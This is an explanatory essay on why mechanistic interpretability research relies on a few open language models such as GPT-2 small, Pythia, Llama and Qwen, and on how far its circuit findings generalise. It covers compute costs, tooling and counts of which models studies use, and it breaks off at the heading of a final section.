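# Why interpretability research concentrates on a few open language models, and how far its findings generalise

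## What does it mean to study the inside of a language model, and which models are studied?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. What the network does with the text depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a huge body of writing. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion. Developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the computation it produces. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

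Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover a trained model's mechanisms, the internal computations by which it produces particular behaviours. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the model into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

Much of this work uses the same few freely downloadable models by default: GPT-2 small, the Pythia suite, Gemma 2, the Llama family and, more recently, Qwen.

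### Why outsiders need the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so researchers can read and change what happens inside it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, contrast it with a closed model such as ChatGPT in a browser, where the user sees only the input and output text. They know of no closed model whose provider shares its internal states, and they conclude that closed models cannot support mechanistic research at all. Company staff can study the internals of their own models, but outsiders cannot rerun the experiments. Providers also change and retire closed models. Two versions of GPT-3.5 that earlier researchers had compared are no longer available, whereas a downloaded copy of GPT-2 stays the same.

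Some questions require more than a model's weights. To find out when a mechanism forms, a researcher also needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training, and often the training data too. Checking whether the mechanism is an accident of one training run requires versions of the model trained the same way but with a different random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights or the order of the data.

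### A sentence about Mary and John

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call the task of supplying that name indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on 100,000 such sentences they generated from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

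All the standard models are transformers, a type of network that works through a text in a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The weights are the same for every sentence, while the activations depend on the sentence. For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this stream and adds something to it. If $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}(x_i)$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer, then the attention step turns the stream into

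$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities. Because the heads' outputs add up, a researcher can remove or replace one and see how this affects the prediction.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token to set how much weight each gets, then copies a mixture of their "values". In the example, only attention can bring the name "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

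Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. It transforms the information the attention heads have moved there.

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual value. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about who gave the apple to whom.

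Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can run GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentence and on a version with other names, then put one head's output from the second run into the first. If "Mary" loses its lead over "John", that head was carrying information the answer depends on. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of the second sentence partly defines the task. If that sentence swaps in a random name, the experiment tests how the model picks "Mary" over that name, which is not quite the same as how it produces "Mary".

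### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for the IOI circuit by working backwards from the output. They used a refinement of patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen routes. Three heads in the late layers contributed most to the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". These heads attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name mover heads.

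These heads pick Mary and not John because another group, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), steers them away from the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads depend on duplicate token heads, which signal that "John" has already occurred. The whole circuit amounts to finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

The full account has 26 heads in seven classes. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by a second route. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely. Backup name mover heads do little until researchers ablate the regular name movers, and then they take over that function. This makes ablation results harder to interpret, because removing some heads also changes what others do.

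The circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues give a smaller figure, 1.1%, because they count pairs of a head and a token position. They tested whether the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, whether it leaves out anything the model uses, and whether it includes anything unnecessary. It did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests. It also explains little about the MLPs. Ablating any single MLP after the first left performance good, but ablating all of these later MLPs together destroyed it. Later researchers have re-examined the circuit, but it is still the field's standard example.

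Other models do IOI as well. Mueller and colleagues tested whether four models would produce the missing name, which is harder than preferring one name to the other. GPT-2 small got 92% right, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 99%, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 82%, and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 69%. Llama's lower score may not mean that it understands the sentence less well, because "John gave an apple to" has other natural continuations, such as "his", and a model that prefers one of them fails this test.

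### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but they are often poor units of meaning. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single neuron, or a single head, responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

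$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_k$ are the directions, and all but a few of the strengths $f_k(x)$ are zero for any given token. The set of directions is the dictionary. Ideally each direction stands for one feature, such as "this name has appeared before". Training rewards the SAE for reproducing $x$ accurately and for using few directions, and neither goal guarantees that the directions are the ones the model computes with. Mueller and colleagues found that for locating specific causal variables, SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons.

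A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained for one place in one model. An SAE trained on GPT-2 small is of no direct use for Llama, so someone has to train new SAEs for every model that researchers want to study this way.

### The standard models

The models differ a lot in what their developers released. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 while it studied the potential for misuse, starting with the smallest version and ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI has never released the training text, 40 gigabytes from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card.

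Pythia is the only model family in the group built for this kind of research. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every size on the same public text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs with new random seeds. They also mention ten GPT-2 training runs from outside the project, with 600 checkpoints each, and ten Llama 2 runs with different seeds, whose checkpoints are not public.

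The other families are general-purpose models, which their developers describe in *Gemma 2* (2024), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). All four reports give much less detail about their training data than Biderman and colleagues do. Meta, for instance, gives the proportions of its mix (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual text) but not the text.

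| Family | Developer, year | Sizes (parameters) | Training data | Intermediate checkpoints | Extra seeds | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 124M ("small"), 355M, 774M, 1.5B | WebText, not public | None from OpenAI; 600 per outside run | None from OpenAI; 10 outside runs at 124M and 355M | Multi-head |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | Ten, from 14M to 12B | The Pile, public; 300 billion tokens | 154 per model | 9 per size from 14M to 410M (five sizes) | Multi-head |
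| Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Not public; 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens | None announced | None announced | Grouped-query, alternating local and global |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | Meta, 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B (3.1 only) | Not public; about 15 trillion tokens | None announced | None announced | Grouped-query |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba, 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Not public; 18 trillion tokens | None announced | None announced | Grouped-query |
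| Qwen3 | Alibaba, 2025 | Six from 0.6B to 32B; also 30B and 235B mixture-of-experts | Not public | None announced | None announced | Grouped-query |

The mixture-of-experts models in the last row use only some of their MLP parameters for any one token.

The attention column matters to anyone looking for a circuit from one model in another. In multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share them. The 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B share 8 sets, and the 14 in the smallest Qwen2.5 share 2. Developers adopted GQA to make models cheaper to run. The Qwen team explains in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) that it makes better use of the memory for stored keys and values. When Google DeepMind compared the two designs in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma, the average benchmark scores were nearly the same (50.3 against 50.8). Similar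 scores do not imply similar mechanisms, though. A name mover head in GPT-2 small has its own values, while a head in Llama 3.1 8B shares its values with three others.

The models also differ in how they were trained. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained to predict the next token of real text. The two smaller Gemma 2 models were trained to match the probabilities that a larger model assigned to every possible next token, a method called distillation.

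### The streetlight effect

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent example of how researchers choose what to study, uses IOI in GPT-2 small four years after the original circuit was published. Its stated reasons are practical: the answer is a single token, so it is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare with. These are good reasons, but similarity between GPT-2 small and the models people now use is not among them.

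The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the answer is most likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a man who drops his keys somewhere else but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Looking under the lamp is sensible if the keys are as likely to be there as anywhere else. Whether researchers are as likely to find what they are looking for in the standard models as in other models is an empirical question.

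One question is whether choosing models for convenience biases which mechanisms researchers find. Mueller and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 small may work in qualitatively different ways from the other models they tested because it is smaller and less capable. If so, the field might have found different mechanisms had it started with Llama.

The other question is whether studying convenient models makes people too confident in general claims. Wang and colleagues put "GPT-2 small" in their title, and their broader conclusion was only that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. Someone who cites their 26 attention heads as the way "language models" identify indirect objects is claiming far more on the same evidence.

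Whether researchers have found a representative set of mechanisms is a separate question from how far each mechanism generalises. The mechanisms found so far could be an unusually narrow set and still all appear in every large model. Researchers could also be wrong about how far each mechanism generalises even if the set is representative.

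## How concentrated is the research?

People who call interpretability research too concentrated might mean that it studies small models, that it studies few model families, or that each paper studies only one model. Any of these can be true without the others. A paper that examines only Llama 3.1 405B studies a single model, but a very large one. A paper that compares GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B covers three families but no large model. If every paper studied only one model and no two papers chose the same one, the field would still cover many models.

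Each kind of concentration also raises a different doubt about whether findings generalise. Larger models might not do the same thing in the same way as the small ones studied. If researchers study only a few families, their findings may depend on those families' design choices or training data. And when a paper covers one model, readers can't tell from it alone whether a mechanism is general or a quirk of that model.

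There is good evidence that researchers concentrated on small models, at least up to 2024. The evidence on model families is patchier. It consists of one careful count that covers research on syntax, expert opinion, a list of six circuit studies and some rough automated counts. There is very little evidence on how many models a typical paper studies.

### Small models

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the best direct count in *NNsight and NDIF*, which introduces software and a shared computing service for experiments on large models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. They excluded papers without experiments, such as surveys and tutorials; papers that used only closed models, custom models or non-transformer architectures; and papers from before 2019. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded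 the largest open-weight model studied and its MMLU score.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Every question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25%. GPT-2 and Pythia score close to that.

Researchers have had better open models to choose from since February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama models. Yet 60.6% of the papers published since then studied no model that scored 40% or more, and only a few studied one that scored at least 70%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a lack of capable open models cannot fully explain the gap, and they suspect that engineering and infrastructure are part of the reason.

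The 60.6% could mislead in either direction. Papers take months to write, so researchers probably chose the models for some early 2023 papers before Llama, a better model, was available. But the method classifies each paper by its largest model, so a paper that does nearly all its work on GPT-2 small and repeats one experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama counts as a study of the Llama model.

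The same survey found that the median open model released in 2019 and 2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in interpretability papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. This ratio can rise without researchers moving to smaller models, because new releases may grow faster than the models under study. Releases did grow fast. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found that the average model downloaded in 2025 was 17 times as large as in 2020.

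Some of the MMLU scores are estimates. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took most scores from two public leaderboards and averaged the two scores when a model appeared on both. A few models, mainly relatives of BERT, a Google model from 2018, appeared on neither, so the researchers gave them the scores of models of similar size. These estimates probably made little difference to the main result, because the two original versions of BERT have 110 million and 340 million parameters, and models that small score near chance.

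The choice of papers is a bigger problem. All 184 come from one survey's reference list, which reflects what its authors thought worth citing, so they are not a random sample of the field. The list also ends in 2024, when Gemma 2 had only just come out. Google DeepMind reports an MMLU score above 50% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which puts it above the 40% threshold for capable models. If many researchers have since moved from GPT-2 small to the smallest Gemma 2, a repeat of the survey would show much higher test scores, even though the models would still be far smaller than the leading ones. For work since 2024, model size is therefore a better measure of the gap than the 40% threshold.

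No similar count exists for 2025 or 2026, but researchers still describe the field in the same way. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that much research uses simplified tasks and small models. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most earlier work either explained simple behaviours in small models or gave only a broad description of complicated behaviours in larger ones. Both claims are informed impressions, and neither paper supports them with numbers.

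### Few families

Sharkey and colleagues write that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has focused on "just three model families": image models built on convolutional networks, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. These are broad types of model, not specific series such as GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. BERT-type models read a whole sentence at once and learn by filling in missing words, while GPT-type models read from left to right and predict the next token.

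In this broad sense, GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen all plausibly belong to one family, so the statement would be true even if researchers divided their time equally among all five. Sharkey and colleagues are worried about architecture. They argue that because nearly everyone studies transformers, the field does not separate model-specific observations from general ones. They give no count, and their statement is not evidence that researchers favour GPT-2 over, say, Qwen.

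A short list of circuit studies is more informative for that narrower question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published circuit studies to test whether an AI agent could reproduce the work of human researchers. They chose studies that explain what each component of a circuit does and group the components by function.

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Parameters |
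|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Supply the name that appears only once | GPT-2 small | 124M |
| Indirect object identification | The same | Pythia-160M | 160M |
| Greater-than | Complete a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 124M |
| Acronyms | Give the initials of a phrase | GPT-2 small | 124M |
| Coloured objects | Name the colour of an object from a list | GPT-2 medium | 355M |
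| Entity tracking | Say which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 7B |

GPT-2 accounts for four of the six studies, and only one of the models has more than 400 million parameters. Because Haklay and colleagues required an explanation for every component, the list fairly represents the detailed work people mean by "known mechanisms". But it contains only six studies, all from 2022 to 2024, and Haklay and colleagues chose them to suit an experiment, so the list can't be used to estimate GPT-2's share of the field.

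The best scholarly count by model name covers a neighbouring area, research on what transformer language models know about syntax. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 such studies, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025, and recorded the models by hand. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, and the BERT variants RoBERTa and mBERT) account for 62%.

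A standard measure from economics, which Longpre and colleagues apply to downloads, helps to show how uneven this is. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of the shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of model $i$. If $n$ models have equal shares, $H = 1/n$, so $1/H$ gives an effective number of models. In the syntax studies, BERT has 30% and the next three models have 32% between them. Even if those three have equal shares, which gives the lowest possible index,

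$$H \geq 0.30^2 + 3 \times 0.107^2 \approx 0.124.$$

The effective number of models is therefore at most about eight, although the studies cover 54. If BERT and its variants count as one family, with a 58% share, $H$ is at least 0.336 and the effective number of families is below three.

This is strong evidence of concentration in research on syntax. It is weaker evidence of concentration in research on circuits, because many of these studies test only a model's outputs, or check whether a simple classifier can read grammatical information from its activations. Only 19% use methods that intervene on the model. BERT, the most studied model, also hardly appears in today's circuit research. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's lead to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions, and find that GPT-type models have dominated the newer studies. The default in syntax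 research therefore changed when a new type of model took over, and GPT-2 small or Gemma 2 could be replaced in the same way.

Other large reviews do not establish how concentrated the research is. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 250 publications that needed access to model weights, but it classified them by how the researchers used the weights and gave no breakdown by model.

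### The move towards Qwen

The only counts of models by name for 2025 and 2026 are automated and cover AI research in general. Keenable, a service that automatically compiles reports from web pages, published two, based on searches up to 24 August 2026. The larger, *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), covers the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI preprints posted on arXiv since December 2022. Llama came first with 5,649 mentions, about 2% of the papers.

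Llama peaked at 2.66% of papers in the last quarter of 2024 and had fallen to 1.92% by the summer of 2026. Qwen rose from 0.10% in early 2024 to 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026, then stood at 1.30% in the incomplete third quarter. Gemma was at 0.88%. Llama's share had gone from more than twenty times Qwen's to about one and a half times.

Mentions in abstracts are an imperfect measure of use, though. An abstract can name Llama only as a comparison, and a paper can run all its experiments on Qwen without naming it in the abstract. Interpretability is also a small part of AI research, and its researchers may choose models differently. Someone training a chatbot wants a strong recent model, while someone looking for a circuit may prefer an old one that others have already analysed.

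The two reports disagree on whether Qwen or Llama came first in 2026, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The smaller one, Keenable's *Qwen overtook Llama in the 2026 research sample* (2026), used a targeted web search that found 88 papers. In the 2026 part of the sample, Qwen had 20 of 67 model mentions and Llama had 12, whereas the larger count put Llama first for the same part of the year. A difference of eight mentions is too small to overturn a count of a quarter of a million papers, but that count covered only titles and abstracts. Both reports show that Qwen has gained on Llama since 2024.

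Download figures show the same pattern. Longpre and colleagues found a shift towards Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Qwen, in Hugging Face data up to August 2025. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026), Qwen dominated the adoption figures for Chinese models at the start of 2026. *The ATOM Report* (2026) lists Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI among the leaders in adoption. But downloads are a poor guide to what scientists study. For example, Longpre and colleagues mention OPT-125M, a small 2022 model that hardly anyone uses but that a popular software package downloads automatically whenever its developers run their tests.

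None of these figures shows how large a share of interpretability papers now use Qwen.

### One model per paper

Researchers often say that a typical interpretability paper explains one behaviour in one model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes most current mechanistic work as interpretation "tailored for a fixed task and model", and lists examples but gives no count. Orgad and colleagues write that many papers fail to check whether their results hold across architectures, datasets and tasks.

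The syntax review allows a rough estimate for its own area. Graichen and colleagues found 609 pairings of a study with a model across the 337 studies, which comes to

$$609 / 337 \approx 1.8$$

models per study. If every study used at least one model, an average of 1.8 means that at least 19% used exactly one. That minimum applies only if all the others used exactly two. Since some studies compared many models, the true share is higher, but the average does not reveal by how much. Half the studies could have used one model, or three quarters.

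The average also depends on what counts as a model. Graichen and colleagues usually counted different sizes of the same model as one, so a study of BERT-base and BERT-large counted as a study of one model. This is sensible for measuring how many model families a study covers, but it hides comparisons across sizes. For example, a paper that traced a circuit through six sizes of Pythia would count as a study of one model, even though it tested whether the circuit also appears in larger models.

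Comparisons between types of model are rarer. In the same review, 13% of the studies compared models that process text in both directions, as BERT does, with models that process it only from left to right. Another 59% examined only the first type, and 28% only the second. This is the clearest figure available on how often researchers test a finding on a substantially different kind of language model, and it too applies only to syntax.

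A proper count for mechanistic interpretability would not be hard to make. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) used a model to extract details from 3,575 genomics papers. One author checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the output. The paper found that 86% of the studies used only one interpretability method. The same procedure could record which language models each interpretability paper used, how large they were and whether the main experiment was repeated on more than one. For syntax, much of the work is already done, because Graichen and colleagues have published their database, which names the models in each study.

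## Why did GPT-2 small and Pythia become the first defaults?

Researchers began with small models because experiments on them take little compute. The software, the tutorials and the circuits people had already found in GPT-2 small better explain why so many began with that model. Meta's OPT-125M and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo 125M are almost exactly the same size, but neither appears in Haklay and colleagues' list of six detailed circuit studies. Pythia became a default because EleutherAI designed it for questions that researchers could not answer using GPT-2.

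### The cost of an experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads matter for a task, and ablates them one at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so this takes 144 runs through the test sentences. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it takes 1,024. Each run also costs more in the larger model, because a transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes. With $H$ heads, $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens of test text, the whole sweep costs about

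$$C \approx H \times 2N \times T$$

operations. The test text is the same for both models, so the ratio of the costs is

$$\frac{1{,}024}{144} \times \frac{8.03 \text{ billion}}{124 \text{ million}} \approx 7.1 \times 65 \approx 460.$$

On a GPU (the kind of processor that runs these models) that sustains ten trillion operations a second, the sweep over 1,000 test sentences of 20 tokens each takes a little over a minute in GPT-2 small and about nine hours in Llama 3.1 8B. A top data-centre GPU could cut the nine hours to less than one, but researchers repeat such sweeps many times as they change the sentences or the ablation method. The ratio of 460 is rough. Without the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, GPT-2 small has 85 million parameters and Llama 3.1 8B about 7 billion, which would raise the ratio to nearly 600.

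The gap widens for more thorough experiments. Ablating heads one by one can miss heads that compensate for each other, as the backup name movers do. Testing every pair takes 10,296 runs in GPT-2 small and 523,776 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), which again uses the IOI task, scores sets of heads by how far they shift the model's answer. In GPT-2 small, no single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but at least one set of three scores above 0.9. Exhaustive testing therefore establishes that three is the minimum number of heads needed to pass that threshold.

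The weights also have to fit in memory. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes.

| Model | Runs to ablate each head once | Cost of the sweep (GPT-2 small = 1) | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 144 | 1 | 0.25 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 460 | 16 GB | One GPU with 24 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 370,000 | 810 GB | At least eleven 80 GB GPUs, so two servers of eight |

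Google's Colab service gives anyone free use of a GPU, typically with about 16 GB of memory. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B would fill that memory, leaving no room for the experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that labs with 80 GB GPUs can study models of up to 70 billion parameters, but that larger models are much harder to study as well as more expensive. For those models, the researcher has to split the model across machines and make the experiment's code work with the split.

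Computing time can limit which models researchers use, even when they are testing whether a finding generalises. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated an earlier study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. The final results took 57 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, and testing and failed runs took another 40.5. They also tested whether the results depended on the prompt's opening word or its subject area, but ran those two analyses only on GPT-2 small, "in the interest of time".

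### TransformerLens

A language model normally returns only its output. To read or change an activation, a researcher has to attach extra code, called a hook, at the right point in the network. That point varies between models because developers name and arrange the parts differently. TransformerLens, a free software library that Neel Nanda released in 2022, provides ready-made hooks with the same names across the models it supports.

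Nanda had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had an internal tool called Garcon. In the original description of TransformerLens, he explains that he wrote it because the open tools frustrated him after he left. He wanted to get from an idea to a result as quickly as possible.

The library gave every activation a fixed name. The residual stream entering the first layer, for instance, was `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` in every supported model. One command ran the model and saved all its activations under these names, and another ran it while the researcher's own code changed some of them. Activation patching then took only a few lines of code, and repeating the experiment on another supported model mostly meant changing the model's name.

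The library's developers had to rewrite every architecture as a variant of one common transformer, and they started with the models already available. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* listed the supported models in December 2022: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, OPT, Pythia, Stanford's retrained copies of GPT-2, and some tiny models of his own. Meta had not yet released Llama. The library could not spread a model over several GPUs, which made the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX hard to use.

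TransformerLens could not support later models until someone rewrote their code. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding new models the biggest pain point of earlier versions and says that support lagged behind the field. Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on 17 April. This version keeps each model's original Hugging Face code and wraps it in an adapter that supplies the common names. It supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the maintainers will remove the old way of loading models in the next major version.

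Software support is therefore no longer much of a reason to prefer GPT-2 small, though the model is still slightly more convenient to use. The first example in the current TransformerLens guide still loads it. Anyone can download GPT-2 without the Hugging Face access token that Llama and Gemma require. When TransformerLens 3.0 came out, its new loader could not yet split large models across several GPUs.

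### How newcomers learned

TransformerLens supported several models about the size of GPT-2 small from early on, but its teaching material singled out GPT-2 small. The library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* tells readers they can load more than 40 models, but its opening examples use GPT-2 small. For a weekend hackathon in January 2023, Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* told participants to copy that demo into Colab, use the free GPU and not spend time on technical setup. Nanda's recommended example of exploratory research was a notebook on indirect object identification (IOI).

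Other teachers also chose GPT-2. StefanHex used it in a tutorial meant to get readers doing practical research in a weekend. Even with a model this small, one reader ran out of GPU memory on Colab and rewrote the tutorial's notebook. In ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, students build a GPT-2-style transformer from scratch and later reproduce the IOI circuit.

Someone who entered the field in 2023 had probably experimented on GPT-2 small before choosing a research question. They had working code for it and knew what normal results looked like. Switching to OPT-125M would have meant giving up that experience without saving any computing time.

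GPT-2 small was also the obvious choice for teachers, because it was already popular. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) reports that the model was the most downloaded for text generation on Hugging Face in May 2021, with 526,000 downloads, compared with 31,000 for the largest GPT-2. That paper studied occupational stereotypes in the model's output, not its internals, and chose GPT-2 small because downloads indicated which models people used.

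### What Pythia made possible

OpenAI released GPT-2 small without intermediate checkpoints, training text or extra seeds. Pythia has all three and a wider range of sizes. Each of these features helps researchers study different questions.

Pythia's 154 checkpoints let researchers see when a mechanism forms during training. Biderman and colleagues saved 143 of them at even intervals, one every thousand training steps. The other 11 are the untrained model and steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512. These early checkpoints matter because some mechanisms form quickly. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one emerge at around step 1,000. With only the evenly spaced checkpoints, the first would be at step 1,000, when these heads were already forming.

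Pythia's range of sizes helps researchers separate the effect of scale from the effect of data. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between the 70-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter versions cannot come from the data. If a circuit in GPT-2 small is missing from Llama 3.1 8B, however, the cause could be the size, the architecture, the training text or the amount of it.

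Public data in a fixed order also allows experiments on the training itself. A researcher can look up exactly what the model read between two checkpoints, or restart training from a checkpoint with altered text. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last part of the training data, retrained the model on that part, and compared the result with the original.

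The extra seeds from PolyPythias show how much depends on chance. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, with 16 checkpoints for each, to ask whether the same kind of head appears at the same time and in the same place. That makes

$$4 \times 9 \times 16 = 576$$

versions of the model, and Trott ran them all on a 2022 Mac laptop. Nobody could do this with Llama 3.1 8B, however much computing power they had, because Meta has not released the other 575 versions.

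Researchers could also use other models to study some of these questions. Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models have more checkpoints per run, which makes them better for following one small model closely. Since 2024 the Allen Institute for AI has also released its OLMo models with their data and checkpoints. But Pythia combined the features early and over a wide range of sizes, and TransformerLens could load it almost as soon as it was released. However, researchers cannot use Pythia to study how a mechanism develops for a task that none of its models can do.

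### Known circuits as test cases

Researchers need to test new interpretability methods, but they usually have no known correct answer to compare the output with. The closest substitute is a circuit that people have already worked out by hand, and most of the detailed ones are in GPT-2.

Automated circuit discovery is an early example. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, who had helped to find the IOI circuit, and colleagues introduced ACDC, a program that treats the model as a network of connected components and works backwards from the output. At each connection it substitutes the value from a different sentence, and if the output barely changes, it deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. Because ACDC always returns a circuit, its developers had to check whether the result was correct. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language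 Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates circuits with ACDC's reproduction of the one that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 small.

The same thing happened with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. A CLT, a relative of the SAE, takes the input to one layer's MLP and uses a few active features to predict what that MLP and all later ones will add to the residual stream. The interpretability company Goodfire trained CLTs on GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* explains that they were tested on the greater-than task because it already had a well-described circuit that relies heavily on MLPs, the part of the model that CLTs analyse.

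In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain neurons in GPT-2 small promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's CLT also had features that favour large numbers, but some did so almost regardless of the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. The CLT also had features for whether a number is odd or even, which Goodfire had not expected.

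Goodfire had reason to find the first result odd only because the 2023 circuit was already known. But knowing that circuit isn't enough to tell which account is wrong. Goodfire picked its features from a single sentence, while Hanna and colleagues combined many. The best cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reached a token accuracy of only 59%, so it is a rough copy of the model, and its errors may explain some of the mismatch.

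Each new test of this kind makes the next one more likely to use GPT-2 small. ACDC was tested on whether it could reproduce the first circuits, and a developer with a new search program now wants to compare it with both ACDC and the human result. Haklay and colleagues' test of AI agents relied on the same circuits. Before testing on Llama instead, a developer would have to pay to run the larger model, find a circuit by hand and, for a method such as the CLT, train a new dictionary.

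Testing different methods on the same model is partly how a science ought to work. When two methods disagree about one circuit in one model, researchers can learn something about the methods, and they can go back and check. If every method had its own model, nobody could tell whether different results came from the methods or the models. But passing the test shows only that a method can recover a known circuit in GPT-2 small, and its developers may have adjusted it until it did.

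### Advice on choosing a model

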